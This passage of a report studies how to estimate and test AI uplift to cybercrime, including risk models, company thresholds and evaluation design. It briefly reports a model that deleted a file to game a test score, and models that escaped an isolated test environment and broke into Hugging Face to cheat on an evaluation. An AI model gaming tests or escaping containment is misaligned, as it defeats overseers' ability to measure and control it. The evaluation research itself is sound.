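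Murray and colleagues arrange all this in a Bayesian network, a diagram whose nodes are factors with several possible states. An arrow from one node to another means that the probabilities of the second node's states depend on the state of the first.

For example, suppose half of all phishing emails are fluent and half are clumsy. A filter lets through 40% of the fluent ones and 20% of the clumsy ones, and employees open 30% of the fluent ones that arrive and 10% of the clumsy ones. The chance that an employee opens any given email is:

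*0.5 × 0.4 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.07, or 7%*

If AI made every email fluent, the chance that an employee opens one would rise to 12%. The same figures also give the chance that an opened email was fluent, which is 0.06 / 0.07, or 86%.

The SaferAI network starts with nodes for benchmark scores. Arrows lead from these to nodes for the number of attackers, the attempts, the steps of the attack and the damage, so changing a score changes the estimate of harm.

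### Nine scenarios

The researchers chose nine scenarios that were common in the past, realistic, and likely to be affected by AI. Like Google's basket of attacks, this selection leans towards crimes that AI can help with, so adding up the nine scenarios would not give AI's effect on all cybercrime.

| Scenario | Attacker | Services bought or sold |
|---|---|---|
| Phishing to redirect invoice payments | One amateur with up to $1,000 | None described |
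| Data theft and extortion | One to three people with about $10,000 | Buys login details |
| Theft of login details | One to three people with about $10,000 | Sells login details |
| Flooding a service with traffic | About ten professionals with up to $1 million | May rent a botnet |
| Ransomware against smaller companies | About ten people with about $1 million | Uses a ransomware service |
| Ransomware against large companies | About ten people with about $1 million | Uses a ransomware service |
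| Sabotage of a smaller power network | A leading cyber-capable institution | None described |
| Sabotage of a large power network | A leading cyber-capable institution | None described |
| Theft of defence secrets | A top unit of a leading nation-state | None described |

For each scenario, they estimated how much harm attackers would cause without significant help from AI. They based these baseline estimates on crime statistics and case histories, mostly from before criminals had widely adopted AI, and an outside expert reviewed each one.

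### From a benchmark score to a ransom

The ransomware scenario for smaller companies (75 to 250 employees) shows how the calculation works. Its attackers are affiliates, who carry out attacks with an operator's ransomware and share the proceeds. Murray and colleagues started from about 700 affiliates and assumed that some 200 of these were groups of about ten people. They assumed that 40% of the groups targeted companies of this size, that 40% of those both stole and encrypted data, and that 29% of those got in through a software weakness. That leaves about ten groups, plausibly between 1 and 40.

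The researchers calculated the number of attempts in three ways. A team of ten could manage about 150 a year, past successes implied about 350, and a group that wanted one ransom a month would need about 400. They settled on 200, with a range of 75 to 500. They set aside a published count of 493 million ransomware attempts in 2022, which would mean about 160,000 attempts per person. Such counts probably include every scan or email.

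The next task is to turn benchmark scores into changes in these figures. The researchers considered 24 benchmarks and rejected most, often because the questions were multiple-choice or another AI marked the answers. They kept Cybench, a set of 40 capture-the-flag (CTF) challenges, and BountyBench, which uses real software weaknesses that had earned bounties.

The researchers ranked the tasks in each benchmark by difficulty and roughly placed the best AI of late 2025 on that scale. On BountyBench, OpenAI's o3 had solved five of the 47 tasks, ranked 3rd, 5th, 29th, 35th and 41st. Those ranks add up to 113. The ranks from 1 to 14 add up to 105, and adding the 15th would bring the total to 120, so the researchers treated o3 as able to solve the 14 easiest tasks. It had solved two of those 14 and three much harder ones.

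Nine of the 43 cybersecurity experts invited then estimated each factor again for attackers with unrestricted access to an AI that could solve every task up to a given point. They gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay between those two. After discussing one another's reasoning, they gave a second set of estimates.

The table below combines the baseline figures. The right-hand column is invented, to show how revised estimates would feed through.

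| Factor | Baseline | With AI (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| Groups | 10 | 15 |
| Attempts per group per year | 200 | 200 |
| Gets in | 60% | 70% |
| Runs malicious code | 50% | 60% |
| Gains wider permissions | 70% | 80% |
| Spreads through the network | 65% | 75% |
| Encrypts the data | 80% | 90% |
| *Chance of completing all five steps* | *11%* | *23%* |
| Victim pays | 30% | 30% |
| Ransom | $100,000 | $100,000 |
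| *Total ransoms per year* | *$6.6 million* | *$20.4 million* |

Raising the success rate of each of the five steps by ten percentage points doubles the chance of completing them all, and adding five more groups brings the total to about three times the baseline. The full risk model also includes victims' recovery costs. It has several other steps that rarely fail, and including them would lower the success rates slightly.

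The $6.6 million is calculated from best guesses, so it doesn't show how uncertain the inputs are. Multiplying the low ends of the ranges for groups and attempts gives 75 attempts a year, and multiplying the high ends gives 20,000. The two estimates are unlikely to both be that far off in the same direction. The researchers therefore used Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer repeatedly picks a random value for each factor from its range, multiplies the values and records the result. If the errors in groups and attempts are independent and follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, 90% of the results would fall between roughly 150 and 10,000 attempts a year. That range is narrower, but its high end is still more than 60 times its low end.

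### Human and AI estimates

The experts estimated AI's effect for only this one scenario, which required 50 sets of estimates from each of them. For the other eight scenarios, Murray and colleagues prompted Claude Sonnet 4.5 to answer as five different specialists, such as a malware analyst and a network defender. One human expert checked its answers for implausible values.

When Claude repeated the experts' scenario, its probabilities stayed within 6% of theirs on average, but its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. These differences compound when multiplied. If the estimates for the number of attackers, the attempts and the damage were each 70% lower, the total would be 97% lower. The human experts' estimate of the increase in harm could therefore be more than ten times Claude's.

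According to the AI-generated estimates, the AI of late 2025 raised expected harm in seven of the nine scenarios, and AI that could solve every benchmark task would raise it further. None of the four factors drove the increase in every scenario. Amateur phishing showed the largest increase, although neither benchmark tests persuasion. Claude justified its estimates by citing AI's ability to research people and write personalised emails, so this result was probably based more on Claude's general knowledge about AI than on the benchmark scores.

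In the other two scenarios, state espionage and ransomware against large companies, AI seemed to reduce harm. Murray and colleagues give two reasons. Claude predicted that AI tools would get in the way of skilled attackers, and its ranges were narrower and more symmetrical than the baseline's. The difference in ranges can lower the estimated harm even if nobody expects less crime, because the researchers calculate the average of a range as (lowest + 4 × best guess + highest) / 6. A range of 1 to 40 with a best guess of 10 averages 13.5, while a range of 5 to 15 with the same best guess averages 10. Three factors that each shrank this way would cut the estimated harm by 59%, so the apparent reduction is weak evidence that AI hinders these attackers.

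The calculations are also out of date. Models that can break into whole simulated networks can probably solve nearly every task in both benchmarks. Once models solve every task, the scores cannot rise, so the estimate of harm would stay the same however much AI improved.

### Purchased services in the baseline

At least four of the nine baselines include services that the attacker buys or could rent. In the ransomware scenario for smaller companies, an operator supplies the attacking group with ransomware and a website for publishing stolen data, and takes about 20% of each ransom. The group's other tools and services cost only a few thousand dollars a month, so Murray and colleagues did not let cost limit the number of attacks. They also set the chance of obtaining the necessary tools at about 100%.

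An AI that writes malware therefore does not raise the estimate by making malware available, which is correct for a group that can already get it from an operator. The AI can raise the estimate only by making later steps more likely to work, encouraging more attacks or increasing the damage. This is close to the purchase baseline in the earlier worked example.

However, the risk model has no separate factor for AI's effect on the suppliers of these services, such as an operator who uses AI to improve the ransomware for hundreds of affiliates at once. An expert who thought of this could raise the estimates for success or the number of attackers, but the calculation doesn't require it.

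The scenario about stolen login details comes closer, because its attacker is a seller. Murray and colleagues modelled the theft in some depth but estimated the harm from buyers' use of the details more roughly, counting only ransomware. They suggest linking such scenarios in future. If AI helped sellers steal twice as many logins, the scenarios for buyers' attacks could then include the extra ones.

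### Companies' thresholds

AI companies have mostly set thresholds instead, which are levels of capability at which a model needs stronger safeguards. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, compared these thresholds for the Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity at the University of California, Berkeley. The table summarises the wording they quoted in January 2026, which companies may have changed since. G42 is a technology group in Abu Dhabi, and Magic develops AI for programming.

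| Company | Who gets the help | What the AI would have to do |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI ("High") | Not specified | Remove bottlenecks to scaling up attacks, including by automating whole operations or the discovery and exploitation of useful weaknesses |
| Anthropic | Not specified | Significantly enhance or automate sophisticated, destructive attacks |
| Google | Not specified | Give enough help with high-impact attacks to add expected harm on a severe scale |
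| Amazon | A moderately skilled person | Help find valuable new weaknesses and automate their exploitation, beyond what public research and tools allow |
| Microsoft ("High") | Someone of low to medium skill | Give meaningful help in creating and carrying out highly disruptive or destructive attacks |
| G42 | Not specified | Automate powerful attacks that could do critical damage |
| Magic | An expert, or someone with a computer science student's ability | Meet any of several tests, such as cutting an expert's cost of finding unknown flaws at least tenfold |
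| Meta | Not specified | Automate a whole scam for much less than black-market services cost, or automate a whole intrusion or the discovery and exploitation of serious flaws, either quickly or for much less than those services cost |

Only OpenAI mentions bottlenecks by name, and the quoted wording gives no method for identifying one. Microsoft comes closest to describing a novice. OpenAI and Meta refer explicitly to automating operations from start to finish, while Amazon's threshold focuses on finding and using software weaknesses.

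Meta is the only company in the comparison that considers the price of buying the same work from criminals, which is in principle a purchase baseline. Its scam scenario includes moving the money, which most cyber tests leave out. However, the thresholds for intrusions and software flaws use "and/or", so a model could cross them by being fast without being cheaper. Only the scam scenario always requires the AI to cost less. Meta also proposes to judge whether a model has the capability for a whole intrusion by whether it can solve complex CTFs as well as a professional, but a CTF score does not show whether the model is cheaper than a criminal supplier.

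Amazon compares its models with publicly available research and tools. It is unclear whether these include a kit for sale on a criminal forum. Google's wording, unusually, refers to expected harm, so applying it strictly would require a calculation similar to SaferAI's and a figure for what counts as "severe".

Jackson and colleagues make five criticisms of the thresholds. The thresholds concentrate on new and dramatic attacks and neglect gradual changes in common ones. They treat risk as yes-or-no instead of as a probability, use undefined words such as "meaningful", and often leave the baseline unclear. Many also leave unclear whether they apply to the model alone or to the model as used by a particular kind of attacker. This last gap matters especially in a market, because a model's uplift depends on what its user can already buy.

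Some companies have tried to be more exact. An early version of OpenAI's framework proposed treating a model as high-risk if it more than doubled an operator's productivity on key cyber tasks. OpenAI later removed this test, and Jackson and colleagues could not find out why.

### A network for phishing

Jackson and colleagues propose Bayesian networks to make thresholds more exact. They point out that engineers already use these networks for rare accidents, such as ship collisions and chain reactions at chemical plants, which have too few past cases for ordinary statistics. They sketch one for phishing, with nodes for AI's command of language, the attacker's skill, email filtering and how quickly defenders adapt, and a final node for whether an employee opens a malicious email.

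Including the defences can change the answer completely. Heiding and colleagues' fully automated emails got clicks from 54% of recipients, and Jackson and colleagues cite another result from the same research in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet detected 97.25% of phishing emails without false alarms. If a company's filter worked equally well, only about 28 of every 1,000 such emails would arrive and about 15 would get a click, compared with 540 without the filter. (Real filters may do worse, and attackers would try to adapt.)

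The sketch has no probabilities yet, so it can't show how close AI is to any threshold. Adding them would require careful use of the evidence. For example, the researchers collected APWG figures showing that quarterly phishing attacks rose by 311% between the second quarters of 2020 and 2025, to 1.13 million. Much of that growth came before ChatGPT, so attributing the whole rise to AI would overstate its effect.

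The researchers also suggest using the availability and cost of malicious AI services on black markets as an input. A network meant to measure uplift for buyers would also need the price and quality of ordinary phishing kits. It would have to extend beyond the victim opening the email to the criminal getting money.

### False precision

A dollar estimate of harm can look like a measurement even when it rests mostly on guesswork. The ransomware scenario assumes ten groups without a count to support that number, and its $100,000 ransom is what the attackers hope to get. Murray and colleagues cite average payments of about $30,000 in 2024 and $5,000 in 2025 to affiliates of LockBit, a well-known ransomware operation. Using the lower figure would cut the baseline ransoms from $6.6 million to about $330,000. The link from benchmark scores to crime is weaker still, because no data exist that could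 confirm it. The researchers advise against using their exact numbers to make decisions.

They defend the estimates by arguing that a vague judgement relies on the same guesses without stating them. Murray and colleagues argue in their methodology paper that a prediction of "significantly" more harm is hard to prove wrong, whereas a forecast of ten times the damage can be checked against the next year's figures. Careless estimates are also easier to spot when they are given as numbers. In the ransomware exercise, one expert gave a value that was a third of the baseline, apparently having overlooked it, and another gave the same answer for every level of AI ability.

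Checking forecasts against real figures is of limited use for now. Counts of phishing disagree about whether it is rising or falling, so only a badly wrong forecast would be noticeable. The baseline ranges are also wide enough to hide large changes. If AI doubled the number of ransomware groups from 10 to 20, the new number would still be well within the original range of 1 to 40.

Comparisons are more reliable than totals because some errors cancel out. If the true ransom is $5,000, both columns of the worked table are 20 times too high, but the right-hand column is still about three times the left. This supports the researchers' advice to use their results for setting priorities and judging the direction of change. Comparisons are still unreliable when the two sides use different kinds of range, as the apparent fall in espionage shows.

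The experts' arguments about the numbers are the strongest reason to make them explicit. The experts disagreed widely about whether an AI that is good at hacking would also be better at negotiating a ransom, and many felt that the benchmarks gave little evidence about this. They also disagreed about whether AI would bring in new ransomware groups. Some thought the hardest part of becoming an affiliate was getting accepted by an operator, since LockBit, for example, had asked newcomers for a one-bitcoin deposit. Others expected newcomers to reuse old ransomware code and do without an operator, though they would then lack a name that victims fear. In the worked table, anyone who believes that operators will keep newcomers out can change 15 groups back to 10, which lowers the total with AI from $20.4 million to $13.6 million.

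## How should evaluations be designed for crime that is divided among specialists?

Better tests could replace some of the guesswork in estimates of harm. RAND, the Frontier Model Forum and others have published advice on designing these tests, but hardly any of it deals with criminals who buy services from each other.

An evaluation should start with the decision it will inform, according to *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025), by Gekker, Segal and colleagues at Pattern Labs, which supplied the 50 challenges for Google's benchmark. The evaluator then describes a specific route to harm, identifies the capabilities that make a critical difference to it, and decides in advance how good a model must be at each to count as dangerous. The paper's example is a decision about whether to allow a model that could help software developers attack the critical infrastructure where they work. These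 developers can already program and know something about the network, so testing the model on those skills would reveal little. They may not know how to spread through the network and do damage, so the evaluator tests the model on that and might set the threshold at a 10% success rate.

The same reasoning would give low priority to any skill that a criminal can reliably buy. Gekker and colleagues don't draw that conclusion. They do describe a scenario in which a talented developer uses AI to write ransomware quickly and sells it to several criminals, but they don't say how to test for it.

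### Whom to test

According to the Frontier Model Forum, AI companies' thresholds for cyberattacks mostly concern two dangers: AI that enables novices to carry out sophisticated attacks, and AI that carries out attacks by itself. The Forum adds that the thresholds generally leave out highly skilled, well-funded attackers, who may be able to do the most harm. Evaluators who tested only for these two dangers would also miss ordinary specialists, such as a malware seller who uses AI to serve more customers.

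The Forum also leaves open how to compare AI that helps a whole population of novices with AI that helps one actor carry out a single huge attack. AI that helps a seller with many customers doesn't clearly fit either category.

CSIS recommends comparing what novices, experts, organisations and states can accomplish with and without a model. An organisation is the closest match to a criminal group with several specialists, but CSIS doesn't explain how to recruit a realistic one, and a team of volunteers wouldn't have a gang's suppliers or its problems with trust. Testing only novices is also risky because others may gain more. Hack The Box's *Stop hiring like it's 2025*, the company's own account of its contest, reports that elite teams gained most from AI.

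Participants' experience with AI matters as well as their security skills. One researcher interviewed by Paskov and colleagues expected someone who had never used generative AI to gain little from it, but thought the same person might succeed after six months of learning. Other interviewees suggested giving participants some training, or grouping them by AI experience before randomly assigning them. Accounting for AI experience could be especially important when criminals specialise, because a gang can give the AI work to whichever member is best at it, or hire someone to do it.

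Testing more kinds of people quickly increases the number of participants needed. On the assumptions used earlier for RAND's novices, detecting an 18-point effect would take about 111 people in each group. An evaluator who wanted to test novices, technical users and security specialists, each with AI, an internet search or an expert on call, would need nine groups, or about 1,000 people. That design would still not test any organisations. By comparison, the 16 studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed with their interviewees had a median of 110 participants.

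### What the comparison group may use

The Frontier Model Forum recommends "bottleneck assessments", which test whether a model does certain tasks significantly better than "other available baseline resources". CSIS wants evaluators to state what resources an actor already has. Either recommendation could cover rented criminal tools, but neither organisation says so explicitly.

Paskov and colleagues' interviewees proposed standard sets of tools for comparison groups in common settings, such as academic research, which would make trials easier to compare. A standard set for criminals would be hard to agree on, because the services on offer change after each police operation, and a beginner can't buy everything that an established group can.

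Researchers also can't send trial volunteers to buy from criminals. They could provide a substitute, such as an expert on call, but the substitute would probably be more reliable than many criminal sellers. The trial could therefore underestimate how much AI helps a buyer who might otherwise be cheated.

It is also hard to keep a comparison group from using AI. Interviewees suggested lending participants restricted laptops, or offering an amnesty after the study so that people could admit to using AI and researchers could exclude their data.

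Even without a comparison group, evaluators have to decide which risk they are measuring. Gekker and colleagues distinguish absolute risk, which comes directly from the model, from marginal risk, which the model adds beyond other technology and information. Residual risk is the risk the model adds if nobody bypasses its safeguards. RAND's trial, in which models could refuse to help, was closest to measuring residual risk. AISI's Zero Energy tests had no comparison group and used models with their safeguards off, so they were closer to measuring absolute risk. The two results therefore differ partly because the evaluators set out to measure different risks.

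### Where to start, and whether anyone defends

In Gekker and colleagues' example, the test starts inside the network because the attacker works there. AISI's earlier ranges also start inside the network, which suits a criminal who buys access but not one who has to break in.

The Frontier Model Forum lists five tasks for bottleneck assessments: planning an attack, finding an unknown flaw, developing complex malware, gaining wider permissions inside a system, and attacking a well-protected target without human help. None of them involves getting paid. This makes sense for companies worried mainly about extreme harm, since sabotaging a power grid does damage whether or not anyone profits. An evaluator studying ordinary crime would also need to test tasks that involve getting paid.

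Gekker and colleagues recommend combining tests of different scope, from single skills to whole operations. Irregular does this, and its results for GPT-6 Astra show one benefit. As Irregular reports, the model solved 20 of 22 single-skill challenges at least once, so those tests have little room left to measure progress. On a set of challenges using real software and hardware, it solved 63% of the easy ones, 30% of the medium ones and 39% of the hard ones. (The older GPT-5.6 Sol solved 14%, 15% and 17%, so the labels seem to be a poor guide to what is difficult for AI.)

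Sperisen and colleagues want evaluators to add active defenders to their tests, partly because models may soon solve every test that lacks them. They also point out that AI may help defenders as well as attackers, which a test of attack alone does not measure.

Adding defenders makes results harder to compare. Suppose an attack has 32 steps, and the defenders have an independent 1% chance of noticing each one. The attacker then has a 72% chance of finishing unnoticed. If the defenders have a 5% chance per step, the attacker's chance falls to 19%. Two evaluators testing the same model could therefore get very different results because one hired slightly better defenders.

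AI defenders would be easier to standardise. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) first checked that its attacking agent could take over every machine in a set of undefended training networks. It then compared how attackers performed on other networks with and without AI defenders, using increasingly sophisticated defences. Because both versions used the same network, it could attribute a difference to the defenders. But an evaluator who later switched to a better defending model could no longer compare new results directly with old ones.

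Many small companies probably have nobody watching their networks at night, so adding defenders doesn't make every test more realistic. Running the same attack with and without defenders, as in *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, covers both kinds of victim, though it costs more.

### What to record

Gekker and colleagues point out that if a test records only whether the model finished, a model can complete 90% of a task, fail at the last step and score zero. They recommend checkpoints that give credit for partial progress. Partial progress is worth more to a criminal who can buy the missing step or sell the unfinished work to someone else.

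They also recommend checking how a model succeeded. In one debugging test, a model had to produce output identical to a file's contents. It deleted the file, produced no output, and got a nearly perfect score.

Some recommended measures concern the economics of crime. CSIS lists speed, scale, reliability, concealment and the expertise an attacker needs, and Google DeepMind's method also covers cost. Gekker and colleagues prioritize capabilities that let attackers scale up, along with bottlenecks and the hardest parts of the work. They suggest randomly varying a task's details to check that the model didn't succeed because of one lucky detail. This could also give some evidence of whether the model can repeat an attack on different targets.

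Recording more outcomes makes a fluke result more likely. If AI had no effect on any of ten independent outcomes, there would still be a 40% chance of at least one being significant at the usual 5% level. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends a 0.5% level for new claims, which would reduce that chance to about 5%. But on the same assumptions as before, the stricter level would raise the number of novices needed for RAND's easiest attack chain from 222 to about 378.

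*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* takes almost the opposite position, concluding that formal significance tests don't make sense for uplift studies, which should aim for a rich description of how AI changes what people do. It argues that nobody currently needs a single yes-or-no answer from these studies. Gekker and colleagues assume that evaluators' results inform decisions that require clear choices, which seems closer to the position of a company deciding whether to release a model.

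When criminals can buy skills, recording which steps people needed AI for still has an advantage over reporting only a single completion rate, because readers can compare those steps with the services for sale.

Aguirre and colleagues at RAND want researchers to standardise benchmarks for cyber uplift and to routinely study people working with AI when assessing a model. They also want governments to require AI companies to report how much uplift their models provide. Without an agreed baseline, though, companies could meet this requirement with figures that aren't comparable.

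### Data from criminal markets

No one appears to have published a proposal for using data from criminal markets, such as prices or the range of services on offer, to design tests of AI capabilities. The closest is probably Aguirre and colleagues' recommendation that security analysts and AI companies build a widely accessible database of correlations between AI misuse and malicious cyber activity. The database could help evaluators see which kinds of misuse tend to accompany real attacks, but it wouldn't show that AI caused the attacks, and the recommendation doesn't mention prices or services.

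The Frontier Model Forum advises companies to update their threat scenarios with reports of real incidents and misuse, which links testing to evidence of crime but not specifically to evidence about what criminals buy. Researchers have data that could provide that second link, including the CrimeBB archive that Hughes and colleagues used to study AI's economic effects on cybercrime. Murray and colleagues included purchased services in their baselines, and Jackson and colleagues suggested using black-market prices for malicious AI services, but both groups were estimating risk rather than designing tests. How to use criminal price lists to define a fair comparison group is still an open problem.

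### Realism, coverage and openness

Realistic tests take longer, and the AI may change before they end. One researcher told Paskov and colleagues that a model had begun refusing more requests after an update, and that the earlier version was no longer available. Interviewees suggested that developers should keep unchanged versions available for the length of a study. This would protect the comparison between groups, but the results would still go out of date. Ranges also go out of date quickly, as AISI's experience with Zero Energy shows.

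Realism can also be dangerous. Gekker and colleagues count the lack of internet access in some tests as a flaw, because real attackers can go online. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models in a cyber evaluation had escaped from their isolated test environment, reached the internet and broken into another AI company, Hugging Face, to get information that would help them cheat on the test. CSIS argues that after such failures, evaluators shouldn't try to reproduce sensitive systems perfectly.

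Evaluators also have to balance how much of a crime they test against their limited resources. Aguirre and colleagues recommend concentrating on bottlenecks, where a little extra help could quickly lead to more successful attacks. This is efficient if the evaluator has found the right bottleneck and it doesn't change.

The bottleneck may move. Suppose a crime has three stages, and a group can complete stage A 50 times a month, stage B 20 times and stage C five times. The group can commit five crimes a month, and stage C is the bottleneck. If AI raises its capacity at stage C to 40, the group can commit 20 crimes a month, and stage B becomes the bottleneck. An evaluator who tested only stage C would overestimate the effect of AI, because the increase from 20 to 40 adds no crimes, and would also miss any AI that improved stage B. A new service for sale could move the bottleneck in the same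 way.

*To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) argues that benchmarks should cover the whole life cycle of attack and defence, because current ones leave gaps and agents' abilities vary widely between tasks. Broad testing is better at catching unexpected progress, but it leaves less of a fixed budget for each task. The proposed benchmarks would also follow MITRE ATT&CK and the attack chain, which leave out most of the business side of crime.

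Publishing a test helps other researchers check it. Jackson and colleagues say that a test's scoring and difficulty should be clear and ideally open to inspection. But publishing detailed tasks could help attackers, and models may learn the answers if the tasks end up in their training data. A published ranking of bottlenecks might also show criminals which services would be most profitable to sell, though experienced criminals probably know a good deal about that already.

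Secrecy also has drawbacks. Paskov and colleagues discussed 16 studies, three of which researchers didn't expect to publish because of commercial or security concerns. One interviewee complained that AI companies' reports often omit whether participants had a day or a week to do a task. That information would hardly help an attacker, so security is a poor reason to leave it out.

Paskov and colleagues' interviewees suggest publishing general results and giving full details only to approved readers. CSIS likewise recommends disclosing enough for an audit without publishing instructions for misuse. The public would have to trust the auditors but could still learn who took part, what they were compared with and how the researchers measured success.

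*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological dangers, shows how much a company can disclose safely. At a minimum, it requires a company to state which capability each test measures, what type of actor the test concerns and how that actor might misuse the model. For full credit, the company must also explain why the test is a suitable measure.

### A checklist for reading an uplift result

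*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* offers a useful first check. A sound claim should fit into one sentence that states who did what task, what AI they could use, how much the outcome changed, compared with what, over what period, and how far the result applies. For crime that involves specialists, the recommendations above suggest some more specific questions:

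1. Who used the AI, and what skills, tools and suppliers did they already have?
2. What could the comparison group use, and did that include anything a criminal could buy?
3. Which capability did the test measure, and which crime is it supposed to be relevant to?
4. Where did the test start and stop, and did anyone defend the target?
5. Did the researchers record partial progress, time, cost and success on different targets, and did they check how the model succeeded?
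6. How large was the effect, and what range of effects would fit the data?
7. Which version of the model did people use, with what software, and were its safeguards on?
8. What work would a criminal still have to do, buy or give to someone else before getting paid?
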